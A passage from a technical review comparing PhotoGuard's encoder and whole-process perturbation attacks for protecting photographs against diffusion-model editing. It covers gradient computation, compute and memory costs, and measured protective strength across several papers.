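For a 100-step chain, the adjoint method saves only the 6.25 MiB of latents that checkpointing stores, so protectors have little reason to accept these errors. An exactly reversible sampler would remove the retracing error, but it would save no more memory and would limit which samplers protectors could use. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* notes a similar restriction for reversible networks, which can recompute activations from later layers only if their designers replace the standard building blocks.

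*Training Free Guided Flow Matching with Optimal Control* (2024) uses the name "adjoint method" for step-by-step vector-Jacobian products. These differentiate the sampler's actual steps and don't have the retracing error that the name might suggest.

### Shortening the chain or cutting the backward pass

A protector can truncate either the denoising chain or the backward pass. PhotoGuard's whole-process attack truncates the chain, running only four denoising steps and differentiating through all of them. The gradient is exact, but for a shorter chain than the forger will use. To truncate the backward pass, the protector runs the full chain but differentiates through only its last $K$ steps. The finished picture then comes from the full chain, but the gradient leaves out the earlier steps.

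Clark and colleagues truncate the backward pass, which works because they are training the denoiser's weights, and those weights act at every step. According to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), the full gradient is unbiased but requires prohibitive memory at scale, while truncation saves memory but gives the earlier steps no training signal.

In image-to-image editing, truncating the backward pass to the last $K$ of the $T$ denoising steps makes the gradient at the pixels exactly zero, because the photograph enters only at the start of the chain. InstructPix2Pix receives the photograph at every step, so the contributions from the last $K$ steps survive. Suppose that each step keeps 90% of the current latent and adds 10% of the source latent, $z_{t-1} = 0.9z_t + 0.1u$. Over ten steps, the derivative of the result with respect to $u$ is $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$, while the last four steps alone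 give $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.34$. The error is harmless here because projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient, and both numbers are positive. In a real editor, the early and late steps may contribute gradients of opposite sign at some pixels, and truncation can then reverse the sign of the total.

In Lee and Kim's experiment, gradients from a truncated chain differed from the exact ones but made a much stronger attack than adjoint gradients through the full process. Lee and Kim still recommend direct backpropagation through the full process where memory allows, and Kassis and colleagues consider the truncated chain's gradients slightly worse than exact ones. Both papers concern attacks on classifiers, which only need to push an image across a decision boundary. Turning a finished edit grey is harder, so truncating the chain could weaken that attack more.

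The table compares these approaches. $A$ is the memory for one step's activations.

| Method | Memory for the chain | Denoising steps per iteration | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store all activations | $T \times A$ | $T$ forward, $T$ backward | Exact |
| Checkpointing or step-by-step products | $A$ plus $T$ latents | $2T$ forward, $T$ backward | Exact |
| Adjoint method | $A$ plus a few latents | About $2T$ forward, $T$ backward | Approximate |
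| Truncated chain of $k$ steps | $k \times A$ | $k$ forward, $k$ backward | Exact for a different editor |
| Truncated backward pass of $K$ steps | $K \times A$ | $T$ forward, $K$ backward | Incomplete, or zero for image-to-image |

### Counting the passes

Over PhotoGuard's 200 iterations, the encoder attack takes 200 forward passes through the encoder, 200 backward passes, and no denoiser passes. The whole-process attack takes the same number of encoder passes, plus 200 each way through the decoder and the following number of forward passes through the denoiser:

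| Denoiser passes in 200 iterations | T = 4 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 800 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| With classifier-free guidance | 1,600 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| With InstructPix2Pix's separate guidance for picture and text | 2,400 | 6,000 | 60,000 |

Each of these has a matching backward pass, and checkpointing adds as many forward passes again.

In ordinary training, a backward pass also takes longer than a forward pass, nearly twice as long according to Chen and colleagues. Part of that time is spent computing gradients for the network's weights. A protector leaves the weights fixed and can skip that part, so a backward pass should take between one and two times as long as a forward pass.

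On that assumption, the four-step attack with guidance and all activations stored takes as much compute as 3,200 to 4,800 denoiser passes. A forger's 100-step edit takes 200 passes, so protecting one picture takes as much compute as 16 to 24 edits. Differentiating through all 100 steps with checkpointing takes the compute of 120,000 to 160,000 passes, or 600 to 800 edits. Gu and colleagues measured 311 seconds per picture for PhotoGuard's whole-process attack and 8.4 seconds for its encoder attack.

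### Why long products become unreliable

An exact gradient through 100 steps may still be a poor guide for the next update. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) analyses how a disturbance spreads along a denoising chain. If step $k$ can stretch a small difference between two latents by at most a factor $L_k$, and also adds a new disturbance $d_k$, the difference $\Delta_k$ obeys

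$$\|\Delta_{k+1}\| \le L_k\|\Delta_k\| + \|d_k\|$$

Here $k$ counts steps in the order they run. Applying the rule repeatedly multiplies the starting difference by every $L_k$, and each later disturbance by the factors of the steps that follow it. The gradient follows the same two patterns. It is a single product when the picture enters once and a sum of products when it enters at every step.

Long products are very sensitive to the size of their factors. If every step multiplies a difference by 0.9, four steps leave 66% of it and 100 steps leave 0.003%. If every step multiplies it by 1.1, four steps enlarge it about 1.5 times and 100 steps enlarge it almost 14,000 times. Guidance can make large factors more likely. At the guidance scale of 7.5 that Salman and colleagues use, the derivative of the noise estimate is

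$$\frac{\partial\hat n_{\varnothing}}{\partial z_t} + 7.5\Big(\frac{\partial\hat n_{c}}{\partial z_t} - \frac{\partial\hat n_{\varnothing}}{\partial z_t}\Big)$$

where $\hat n_c$ and $\hat n_\varnothing$ are the estimates with and without the prompt. Wherever the prompt changes how the denoiser reacts to the latent, guidance multiplies that change by 7.5.

Projected gradient descent ignores the size of the gradient, so a uniformly tiny or huge gradient does no harm unless its values are too small or too large for the computer to represent. Uneven stretching is a bigger problem. If each step multiplies one direction in the latent by 1.1 and another by 0.9, the first outweighs the second by a factor of about 2 after four steps and about 500 million after 100. The sign of the gradient at nearly every pixel then depends on a few directions in the latent, which may not be the most useful ones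 for the protector. A chain that magnifies small differences this much can also have a quite different gradient after a single update, which moves every pixel by up to two brightness levels.

Clark and colleagues found that gradients exploded in practice as they differentiated through more of the 50 steps, and training worked less well. In their tests on aesthetic quality, performance fell once they went beyond the last ten steps. Limiting the gradient's size helped but didn't close the gap, which suggests that its direction had become less useful too. A longer exact gradient can therefore give worse results than a shorter incomplete one, even before counting the extra time. They took gradients with respect to the denoiser's weights, not a photograph's pixels, so their results don't show how many steps are best for immunization.

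### Averaging over random noise

Because the forger's noise is unknown, a protector can average gradients over $R$ independent runs. This takes $R$ times as much computation but shrinks the random error only by a factor of $\sqrt R$.

Suppose the average gradient at some pixel is 0.001 and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.003. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single run gives the wrong sign 37% of the time, and an average of 20 runs gives the wrong sign 7% of the time. Drawing new noise in each iteration also helps, because wrong moves partly cancel over 200 iterations, but the perturbation keeps shifting.

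The random variation can be far larger than the effect of the perturbation. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, purified clean and perturbed copies of pictures 100 times each. The difference between the clean and perturbed copies was tiny compared with the spread of the purified results, and the two sets of results overlapped more as the purifier added more noise.

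Researchers who attack purifiers therefore average gradients over many runs. Lee and Kim use 20 runs for each gradient, and Kassis and colleagues use up to 128 on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* (2024) criticises an earlier attack that computed the full gradient with checkpointing but used too few iterations or noise samples, which made the defence look stronger than it was. With 20 runs per update, the 100-step attack on a single photograph would need 800,000 forward passes through the denoiser and as many backward passes, before any recomputation.

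Averaging adds less computation when the runs share most of their steps. Clark and colleagues generate a picture once, add a small amount of fresh noise to it several times, and differentiate only through the final denoising step. Using two noisy copies made training about twice as efficient for roughly 10% more computation. Gu and colleagues run the first part of the chain once, then branch into four continuations with different noise. They draw that noise at the start and reuse it in every iteration, so the objective stays the same between updates, but the perturbation can adapt to those particular draws. In their tests on unseen seeds, four continuations generally protected better than one, while eight took much longer without consistently improving protection.

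## Measured time and memory per image

Four papers timed both of PhotoGuard's attacks. The whole-process attack took 4 to 42 times as long as the encoder-only attack, and differences in settings probably account for much of that range.

Gu and colleagues took the most recent measurements, on Stable Diffusion 3. Lee and colleagues used the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and timed the attacks on both a CPU and a GPU. *Targeted Attack Improves Protection Against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (Zheng, Liang and Wu, 2023) uses PhotoGuard as a baseline for its own protection method and labels the whole-process attack "PhotoGuard+". *DiffVax* (Ozden, Kara and colleagues, 2024) compares both attacks with a trained network that produces perturbations directly.

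The table gives time and peak GPU memory per picture. A dash marks a setting that the source doesn't give with its measurements.

| Source | Hardware | Model and resolution | Iterations | Denoising steps | Encoder attack | Whole-process attack | Time ratio | Memory ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | RTX 5090 | SD 3, – | 20 | – | 8.4 s | 311.0 s | 37.0 | – |
| Lee and colleagues, GPU | – | SD 1.5, 512 × 512 | 100 | 50 or 4 | 8.01 s, 6.51 GB | 212.46 s, 30.84 GB | 26.5 | 4.7 |
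| Lee and colleagues, CPU | – | SD 1.5, 512 × 512 | 100 | 50 or 4 | 315.71 s | 2,706.84 s | 8.6 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | RTX 3080 Ti for the encoder attack, A100 for the other | SD 1.5, 512 × 512 | – | – | 21.06 s, 6.16 GB | 878.43 s, 16.79 GB | 41.7 | 2.7 |
| Ozden and colleagues | – | SD inpainting, – | – | – | 207.00 s, 9,548 MiB | 911.60 s, 15,114 MiB | 4.4 | 1.6 |

### Iterations, cards and precision

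The whole-process attack has similar totals in the first two rows because the slower run used fewer iterations. Lee and colleagues ran 100 iterations at 2.1 seconds each, while Gu and colleagues ran 20 at 15.6 seconds each. With the 200 iterations that Salman and colleagues used, the attack would take about 7 minutes per image at the first speed and 52 minutes at the second.

The iteration count cancels out of the time ratio only if it is the same for both attacks. Different counts could explain the low ratio that Ozden and colleagues found. Their encoder attack took 207 seconds, about 26 times as long as Lee and colleagues' took on a GPU. One public demo of the encoder attack runs 1,000 iterations for inpainting. If Ozden and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations of the encoder attack and 200 of the whole-process attack, each iteration would have taken 0.21 seconds for the encoder attack and 4.6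 seconds for the whole-process attack, a ratio of 22. The main text of *DiffVax* gives no iteration counts, so this is only a possible explanation.

Zheng and colleagues used PhotoGuard's official notebooks with their default settings, apart from a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255 and a mask covering the whole picture. They ran the encoder attack on an RTX 3080 Ti, a gaming card, but ran the whole-process attack on an 80 GB A100, a data-centre card, because that attack needed more than 16 GB of memory. Their ratio of 41.7 therefore reflects the difference in cards as well as attacks. The A100 is probably faster for this work, so the ratio would probably have been higher on a single card.

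Hardware alone can change the ratio. Moving from a CPU to a GPU made Lee and colleagues' encoder attack 39 times faster but their whole-process attack only 13 times faster. They don't explain the difference, but it may arise because the denoiser processes small arrays one step after another, which could leave more of the GPU idle than encoding a full-size picture does.

Time and memory also depend on numerical precision, because 16-bit numbers take half the memory of 32-bit numbers and many GPUs process them faster. Gu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues don't state which precision they used, and Zheng and colleagues specify 16-bit numbers only for their own method.

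Peak memory depends on the length of the chain, the precision and how the code computes attention. The number of iterations has almost no effect, because the software discards one iteration's activations before starting the next. For the encoder attack, Lee and colleagues measured 6.51 GB and Zheng and colleagues measured 6.16 GB, but for the whole-process attack they measured 30.84 GB and 16.79 GB, respectively.

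Zheng and colleagues' own method uses a more memory-efficient attention routine and gradient checkpointing inside the denoiser. A protector could add both to the whole-process attack to reduce its memory use below even the lower figure.

### The missing chain length

The time ratio depends on how many denoising steps the attack differentiates through. Let $C_{\mathcal{E}}$, $C_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $C_S$ be the time for a forward and backward pass through the encoder, the decoder and one denoising step. With $k$ steps and equal numbers of iterations, the ratio is

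$$r_k = 1 + \frac{C_{\mathcal{D}} + k\,C_S}{C_{\mathcal{E}}}$$

Son and colleagues report that PhotoGuard's chain has four steps, but neither Gu and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues give the length of the chains they timed. Lee and colleagues list 50 inference steps for the methods that optimise a perturbation for each image and say that other settings follow the original implementations, so it is unclear whether the gradient passed through 50 steps or four.

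The CPU times suggest that the editor ran only a few denoising steps. A ratio of 8.6 means the decoder and all the denoising steps together took 7.6 times as long as the encoder. Fifty steps with classifier-free guidance require 100 denoiser evaluations, so each would have taken less than 8% of the encoder's time, which seems too little for the largest network in the editor. Four steps would require only eight evaluations, each of which could take up to 95% of the encoder's time.

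If the chain did have four steps, a full 100-step chain would take 25 times as long to differentiate. The GPU ratio would rise from 26.5 to as much as

$$1 + 25 \times (26.5 - 1) \approx 640$$

This is an upper limit because the decoder still runs only once. At Lee and colleagues' speed, 100 iterations would take up to 85 minutes per picture, or around two hours with checkpointing between steps. If they had differentiated through 50 steps, doubling the chain to 100 would raise the ratio only to about 52. A measured ratio of 27 is therefore little help in estimating the compute for a full chain unless the number of steps is known.

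The ratio that Gu and colleagues measured probably doesn't come from a single four-step chain. They also timed versions of their own method that differ only in the number of extra denoiser predictions per iteration. Each extra prediction, including its backward pass, added 0.08 to 0.14 seconds. At that speed, four denoising steps would take about half a second. But a whole-process iteration took 15.1 seconds longer than an encoder iteration, enough time for 110 to 180 predictions.

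The estimate is rough because a GPU may process several predictions together faster than a chain run one step at a time. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the whole-process attack involved extra computation. Gu and colleagues may have used a longer chain, averaged gradients over several runs before each update, or recomputed activations to fit the attack into memory. It would therefore be wrong to multiply their ratio by 25 to estimate the time for a 100-step chain.

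### What a protector can run

At the measured speeds, one machine working without a break could protect the following numbers of pictures per day:

| Measurement | Encoder attack | Whole-process attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, RTX 5090 | 10,300 | 280 |
| Lee and colleagues, GPU | 10,800 | 410 |
| Lee and colleagues, CPU | 270 | 32 |
| Zheng and colleagues, two different cards | 4,100 | 98 |
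| Ozden and colleagues | 420 | 95 |

For someone with 20 photographs to post, either attack is feasible on a suitable GPU. At Lee and colleagues' GPU speeds, the encoder attack would take about 3 minutes and the whole-process attack 71 minutes. On their CPU, the encoder attack would take 1 hour 45 minutes and the whole-process attack 15 hours. The difference matters more for a photo agency or a social network. At the speeds Gu and colleagues measured, 10,000 pictures would take 23 hours with the encoder attack and 36 days with the whole-process attack.

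The figures in the table are for a machine that protects one picture at a time. The encoder attack leaves most of a large GPU's memory free, so a protector could process several pictures together. This would increase the number of pictures per day if a single picture doesn't keep the GPU fully busy. The whole-process attack leaves less memory for this.

Memory determines whether a home computer can run an attack at all:

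- An 8 GB graphics card is large enough for the encoder attack as Zheng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues ran it. Ozden and colleagues' version used 9.3 GiB, which calls for a 12 GB card such as the RTX 3080 Ti.
- The whole-process attack used 14.8 GiB in Ozden and colleagues' test. A 16 GB card could just hold this if other programs used little of its memory.
- Zheng and colleagues' version of the whole-process attack needs a 24 GB card such as the RTX 4090.
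- Lee and colleagues' version would nearly fill the 32 GB of an RTX 5090, the card on which Gu and colleagues ran theirs.

These requirements apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and similar inpainting models, except for Gu and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3. A larger editor or a higher resolution would need more memory. Checkpointing could let the whole-process attack run on GPUs with less memory, but protecting each picture would take longer.

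### Equal iterations and unequal compute

None of the four papers compares the two attacks at equal computation. Gu et al. and Lee et al. run both for the same number of iterations, which isolates the effect of changing the objective on time and memory. But someone with five minutes of GPU time to protect each image needs to know which attack protects better in that time, and a comparison at equal iterations doesn't show this.

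Gu and colleagues spent 311 seconds on 20 whole-process iterations, enough time for about 740 iterations of the encoder attack. Extra iterations may help little once the picture's latent has stopped getting closer to the target. The protector could instead run the 20-iteration encoder attack 37 times, with different target latents or random starting perturbations, and keep the result that best disrupts a few test edits. Time spent on the test edits would reduce the number of attempts somewhat. This search would also make the choice of target latent less of a guess.

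Running the whole-process attack for less time would not work either. On Gu and colleagues' hardware, it would not complete a single iteration in 8.4 seconds. Lee and colleagues' version would complete three iterations in the time their encoder attack takes. With Salman and colleagues' step size, three iterations can change a pixel value by at most 6 brightness levels, while their budget allows 16.

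A fair comparison would give both attacks the same time limit, long enough for the whole-process attack to run properly, and let the encoder attack use all of it. It would score both sets of edits with the same prompts and seeds. It would also tune the step size and number of iterations separately for each attack, because settings that suit one objective may leave the other far from its best result.

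## Same-model comparisons of protective strength

Researchers generally regard the whole-process attack as the stronger of PhotoGuard's two methods. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025), for example, describes the encoder attack as offering "simplicity but limited protection" and the whole-process attack as a stronger defence that requires a lot of computation. The original 2023 experiment supports this view. Three later papers report tests of both attacks on the models used to make the perturbations, with results much less favourable to the whole-process attack.

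### The original comparison

Salman and colleagues made 60 inpainting edits with Stable Diffusion v1.5, using various pictures and prompts, and measured how far the protected edits had moved from the clean ones made with the same seeds:

| Metric | Stronger protection | Random noise | Encoder attack | Whole-process attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Higher | 82.6 | 130.6 | 167.6 |
| PSNR | Lower | 19.21 | 14.91 | 13.58 |
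| SSIM | Lower | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| VIFp | Lower | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| FSIM | Lower | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

FID here compares the set of protected edits with the set of clean edits, and would be zero if the two were identical. The whole-process attack led on these five metrics and on six others in the paper.

The encoder attack produced most of the whole-process attack's effect, lowering PSNR by 4.3 decibels relative to random noise, compared with 5.6. The 1.3-decibel difference is small next to the variation between edits, which had standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.2 decibels, so the encoder attack may well have changed the edit more for some pictures. The difference in the averages is harder to attribute to chance, because its standard error would be about 0.5 decibels if the 60 edits were independent.

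Salman and colleagues therefore had reasonable evidence that their whole-process attack changed inpainting edits more than the encoder-only attack did. They did not report a separate test with prompts that the optimisation had not used, which matters because a forger is unlikely to type the same prompt as the protector.

### Image-to-image editing

Lee and colleagues compared the attacks on the same model but with image-to-image editing. They generated 500 pictures, 50 for each of ten subjects such as buses, zebras and women. Each subject had two editing prompts; for a bus, "A photo of a truck" changes the object and "A bus in the desert" changes the background. Both attacks had a budget of 16/255 and ran for 100 iterations. The editor ran 50 denoising steps at a strength of 0.8, and the scores are averages over ten random seeds. A second test used ImageNet-Edit, a set of real photographs.

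| Metric | Stronger protection | Generated: encoder | Generated: whole-process | Real: encoder | Real: whole-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Lower | 14.75 | 14.71 | 14.71 | 14.50 |
| SSIM | Lower | 0.386 | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.441 |
| VIFp | Lower | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.093 | 0.125 |
| FSIM | Lower | 0.637 | 0.660 | 0.638 | 0.668 |
| LPIPS | Higher | 0.584 | 0.552 | 0.605 | 0.544 |
| Similarity to source | Lower | 0.677 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.664 |

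The last row compares the edit with the original picture, rather than with the clean edit, using the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors. A low value means that little of the original's content survives. Without protection, the similarity was 0.744 for the generated pictures and 0.714 for the real ones.

The two attacks were about equally strong on the generated pictures. The PSNR difference of 0.04 decibels is negligible compared with the reported spreads of 0.7 and 1.0 decibels, and the encoder attack's LPIPS lead of 0.032 is about as large as the spread in that metric. The spreads were much smaller on real photographs: the encoder attack led on LPIPS by 0.061, with spreads of 0.010 and 0.007, and the whole-process attack led on PSNR by 0.21 decibels, with spreads of 0.10 and 0.13.

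Changing the wording of the prompts made little difference. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write longer, more detailed versions, the PSNRs were 15.18 for the encoder attack and 15.13 for the whole-process attack. When they used background prompts that didn't name the subject, such as "at the beach", the encoder attack did slightly better on five of the six metrics.

Human ratings also do not support the usual view that the whole-process attack is stronger. In a study with 20 pictures, 20 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked five protection methods by how well each disrupted the intended edit, with 5 as the best rank. The encoder attack averaged 2.49 and the whole-process attack 2.23, a small difference for a study with so few pictures.

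The type of editing could explain why these results differ from the 2023 ones. In image-to-image editing, every part of the new picture starts from the photograph's latent, so a corrupted latent can damage all of it. In inpainting, the prompt supplies most of the new content, so an attack can gain more by suppressing the prompt's influence. Lee and colleagues also ran half as many iterations as Salman and colleagues, and the length of the chain they differentiated through is unclear. Neither paper reports an experiment that varies one of these factors alone.

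### When the forger uses a different instruction

Gu and colleagues designed their comparison around instructions that the protector can't foresee. They took 500 pictures from the Pico-Banana dataset, including landscapes, artworks, news photographs and portraits of public figures. Each picture came with an editing instruction, which they used to optimise the perturbation for every method that needs text. They then tested each picture with that instruction and five new ones, for a total of 3,000 combinations.

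The test used Stable Diffusion 3 and InstructPix2Pix. Every method had a budget of 8/255 and 20 iterations, and the test edits used new random seeds.

Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL judged the edits for the immunization success rate (ISR). Each model received the original picture, the protected edit and the instruction, and answered whether the edit failed to follow the instruction and whether artefacts or distortion made it unusable. An edit counted towards the ISR if each model answered yes to at least one of these questions.

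With the original instruction, the whole-process attack had an ISR of 66% on Stable Diffusion 3, against 58% for the encoder attack. On InstructPix2Pix, both reached 83%. With the five new instructions, the encoder attack was slightly ahead, by 67% to 64% on Stable Diffusion 3 and by 82% to 81% on InstructPix2Pix.

The encoder attack is a useful control because its perturbation doesn't depend on the instruction. Any change in its score comes from the new instructions or from measurement noise. Its ISR on Stable Diffusion 3 rose by 9 points, which suggests that the judges were more likely to fail edits made with the new instructions, whatever the protection. The whole-process attack's ISR fell by 2 points on the same instructions, a loss of 11 points relative to the encoder attack.

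The same pattern is clearer in the similarity metrics. On InstructPix2Pix, the encoder attack's PSNR rose only from 13.93 to 14.37 when the instruction changed, while the whole-process attack's rose from 13.16 to 16.76. On Stable Diffusion 3, the encoder attack's LPIPS fell from 0.325 to 0.301, and the whole-process attack's fell from 0.395 to 0.299. Most of the whole-process attack's extra effect therefore applied only to the instruction used to make the attack.

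Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, had run a similar test earlier, in the paper that introduced ISR. They used 100 pictures, five new prompts for each, a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255) and 100 iterations. Their judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested a third editor, HQ-Edit, which follows written instructions as InstructPix2Pix does. The table puts the success rates from both papers together:

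| Source and editor | Original instruction: encoder | Original instruction: whole-process | New instructions: encoder | New instructions: whole-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 | 58% | 66% | 67% | 64% |
| Gu and colleagues, InstructPix2Pix | 83% | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Dong and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 | 63% | 67% | 54% | 48% |
| Dong and colleagues, HQ-Edit | 84% | 88% | 62% | 51% |
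| Dong and colleagues, InstructPix2Pix | 75% | 69% | 51% | 55% |

In four of the five rows, the whole-process attack did worse relative to the encoder attack once the instruction changed. In the fifth, Dong and colleagues' test on InstructPix2Pix, the whole-process attack went from 6 points behind the encoder attack to 4 points ahead.

Several of these differences could be due to chance. In Dong and colleagues' test, each success rate for the original prompt comes from 100 edits, so a 4-point lead means little. The rates for new prompts come from 500 edits each, and the 11-point difference on HQ-Edit is too large to dismiss as chance. That difference is the largest in the table and favours the attack that needs less computation.

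### Why the lead might disappear

A whole-process perturbation counteracts one particular edit. If the protector optimises it with the instruction "make it afternoon", it will be tuned to suppress the changes the editor makes in response. Another instruction adds different content in different parts of the picture, which the perturbation may do little to suppress. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that each instruction sends the latent through a different sequence of intermediate states during denoising, and that a perturbation optimised along one sequence can overfit to it.

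A simplified model shows how overfitting can reverse the ranking. Suppose the gradient at each pixel is $g + h_c$, where $g$ is the same for every instruction and $h_c$ is specific to instruction $c$. The attack moves each pixel according to the sign of $g + h_0$, where $h_0$ belongs to the original instruction. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed across pixels, with variances $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_h^2$, and the loss responds linearly, the fraction of the effect that remains under a new instruction is

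$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_h^2}$$

With equal variances, the whole-process attack keeps half of its effect under new instructions. Suppose an encoder-only attack has 70% of the whole-process attack's effect under the original instruction, and keeps all of it under new ones because it never used the instruction. The encoder-only attack would then trail by 70 to 100 under the original instruction and lead by 70 to 50 under new ones.

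Gu and colleagues used new seeds in both tests, so any loss from a change of seed should already affect the scores for the original instruction. Overfitting to the random noise therefore can't explain the drop by itself. Results from SPIN, their own method that needs less computation, give some support to their argument about paths. On InstructPix2Pix, averaging over four random continuations of an edit instead of one lowered PSNR by 0.3 decibels with the original instruction and by 1.4 decibels with new ones. On Stable Diffusion 3, it lowered PSNR by 0.75 and 0.62 decibels, so the extra continuations did not help more with new instructions there.

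Optimising the whole-process attack over several instructions at once might preserve more of its advantage over encoder-only attacks, but it would multiply the computation by the number of instructions. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues tried this, so their results show the weakness only of whole-process attacks fitted to a single instruction.

Optimising through a truncated chain could also weaken the whole-process attack, because the forger's edit runs the full chain. That mismatch exists with both the original instruction and new ones, so it could lower the attack's scores in both tests, but it doesn't readily explain why the attack led in only one.

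The settings may have put the whole-process attack at a disadvantage. Gu and colleagues ran every method for 20 iterations, whereas Salman and colleagues used 200. The whole-process loss depends on the entire edit, so its gradient may change direction more often between updates, and the attack may need more iterations to converge. Researchers also have little incentive to tune the older methods they compare with their own, and sometimes can't run them as designed. *Immune2V*, for example, had to test a reduced version of the whole-process attack.

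Both attacks on Stable Diffusion 3 had the same budget, but their perturbations differed in size. Protected pictures had a PSNR of 31.7 decibels against their originals with the encoder attack and 33.2 with the whole-process attack, which correspond to typical changes of about 6.6 and 5.6 brightness levels, out of a permitted 8. The smaller perturbation might mean that the whole-process attack had not finished optimising. However, SPIN's perturbations were smaller still, at about 4.3 levels, and they protected best.

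Noise in the judges' verdicts is another possible explanation, at least for the success rates. All ten methods that Gu and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 3 with the original instruction have an even ISR. This would happen if the judges had rated only 50 edits per method, because each edit would be worth two percentage points. With 500 edits per method, the chance of ten even numbers would be about one in a thousand. Gu and colleagues don't report how many edits the judges rated for these rates. If it was 50, the whole-process attack's 8-point lead amounts to four edits and could easily be chance.

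Results for two other methods in the same test also suggest that these rates are unreliable. With new instructions, AdvDM's ISR fell from 84% to 68% and MIST's rose from 56% to 66%, although each method's LPIPS fell by only about 0.02. Such small changes in the methods' effects on the picture do not readily explain why the two rates moved so far in opposite directions.

On both editors, the similarity metrics show that the whole-process attack loses much more of its effect than the encoder attack when the instruction changes. These metrics don't depend on the judges, so judge noise can't explain the whole pattern. Overfitting to the instruction best explains this result.

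### How the choice of metric changes the winner

Even with the original instruction, which attack is stronger can depend on the metric. In Gu and colleagues' test on InstructPix2Pix, the whole-process attack was stronger by PSNR and SSIM, the encoder attack was stronger by VIFp, FSIM and LPIPS, and the two had the same ISR. Lee and colleagues found the same split among the five similarity metrics on both of their image sets.

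This may reflect the kind of damage each attack does. PSNR responds strongly to broad changes in colour and brightness, such as when an edit drifts towards flat grey. FSIM and LPIPS give more weight to edges, textures and other features, which artefacts from a corrupted latent could disturb more. Neither paper tests this explanation. In Salman and colleagues' experiment, the whole-process attack did better on every metric, so the split doesn't occur in every setting.

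Dong and colleagues object to all similarity metrics because these metrics ignore the prompt. In one of their examples, the prompt was "make her a witch", and the edit of the unprotected picture gave the woman heavy witch makeup. After protection with the whole-process attack, the editor gave her a pointed hat instead. The PSNR between the two edits was 14.5, low enough to suggest strong protection, but the second edit still showed a witch. An edit of a picture protected with a different method also showed a witch, with a PSNR of 21.3.

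The results for the encoder attack conflict in a similar way. On Stable Diffusion 3, the attack's PSNR fell from 18.1 with the original prompts to 15.9 with the new ones, and its LPIPS rose from 0.38 to 0.46. Both changes suggest stronger protection, but its ISR fell from 63% to 54%. The new prompts may have allowed more edits that looked different from each other but still did what the forger asked.

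CLIP similarity takes the prompt into account, but Dong and colleagues found it too coarse. In one case, a picture without a crown scored higher against a description of someone wearing a crown than a correctly edited picture did. This weakens the 2023 evidence that the whole-process attack makes the editor ignore the prompt, because the numerical part of that evidence is a fall in CLIP similarity.

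To check ISR against human judgement, Dong and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 edits. The raters agreed with the judge models on 74% of the final verdicts, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (76%). But two raters guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 74% is only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Frequent errors also make real differences look smaller. If the judges mislabelled a fifth of successful edits and a fifth of failed ones, a true 10-point difference would appear as 6 points. Gu and colleagues used different judge models and do not report checking them against human ratings.

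More seriously, neither paper reports the ISR of unprotected pictures. Editors sometimes fail even without protection, and ISR counts each such failure as a success for the protection. In Gu and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3 with new instructions, the encoder attack had a PSNR of 19.8 and the whole-process attack 20.2, against 20.8 for random noise with the original instructions. Neither attack changed the edits much more than random noise did, yet the judges failed about two thirds of the edits. Many of these would probably have failed without protection. A high rate of ordinary failures leaves less room for two attacks to differ, which could partly explain why both scored above 80% on InstructPix2Pix.

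ISR also combines two kinds of failure. The distinction matters here because Salman and colleagues expected only the whole-process attack to make the editor ignore the prompt. The judges answer a separate question about each kind, but neither paper gives those answers separately for the two attacks. Publishing them would directly test the original argument for the whole-process attack, without any new edits.

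Similarity metrics nevertheless remain in use. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) measures success as a large deviation from the clean edit, using the same five metrics as Lee and colleagues. Similarity metrics are practical because they take little compute, give the same result every time and don't change when a company updates its judge model.

Neither approach directly measures whether the edit still shows the person in the photograph. If an editor turns the tennis spectators into two strangers in wedding suits, the result follows the prompt and may look flawless, but it is useless to someone who wants to deceive people about those men. ISR could still count this as a failure of protection. Lee and colleagues' measure of similarity to the source photograph comes closer to capturing whether the person is still shown, although CLIP compares general content, not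 identity. On that measure, the whole-process attack did better on generated pictures and the encoder attack did better on real photographs.

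## Transfer to other models, processed images and commercial editors

A protector rarely knows which editor a forger will choose, so a perturbation computed with one model needs to work on others. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states that such perturbations do not transfer between diffusion models. Lee and colleagues, however, found both PhotoGuard attacks roughly as strong on two other versions of Stable Diffusion as on the one used to compute the perturbations, and only somewhat weaker on InstructPix2Pix. The findings are compatible because those models share much with the original, probably including the encoder.

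### Relatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Lee and colleagues computed every perturbation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same budget and number of iterations as in their same-model test. They then edited the protected pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and InstructPix2Pix, and ran a separate test on Stable Diffusion 3. In the table, "similarity" is again the CLIP similarity between the edit and the source photograph, and a lower value means stronger protection.

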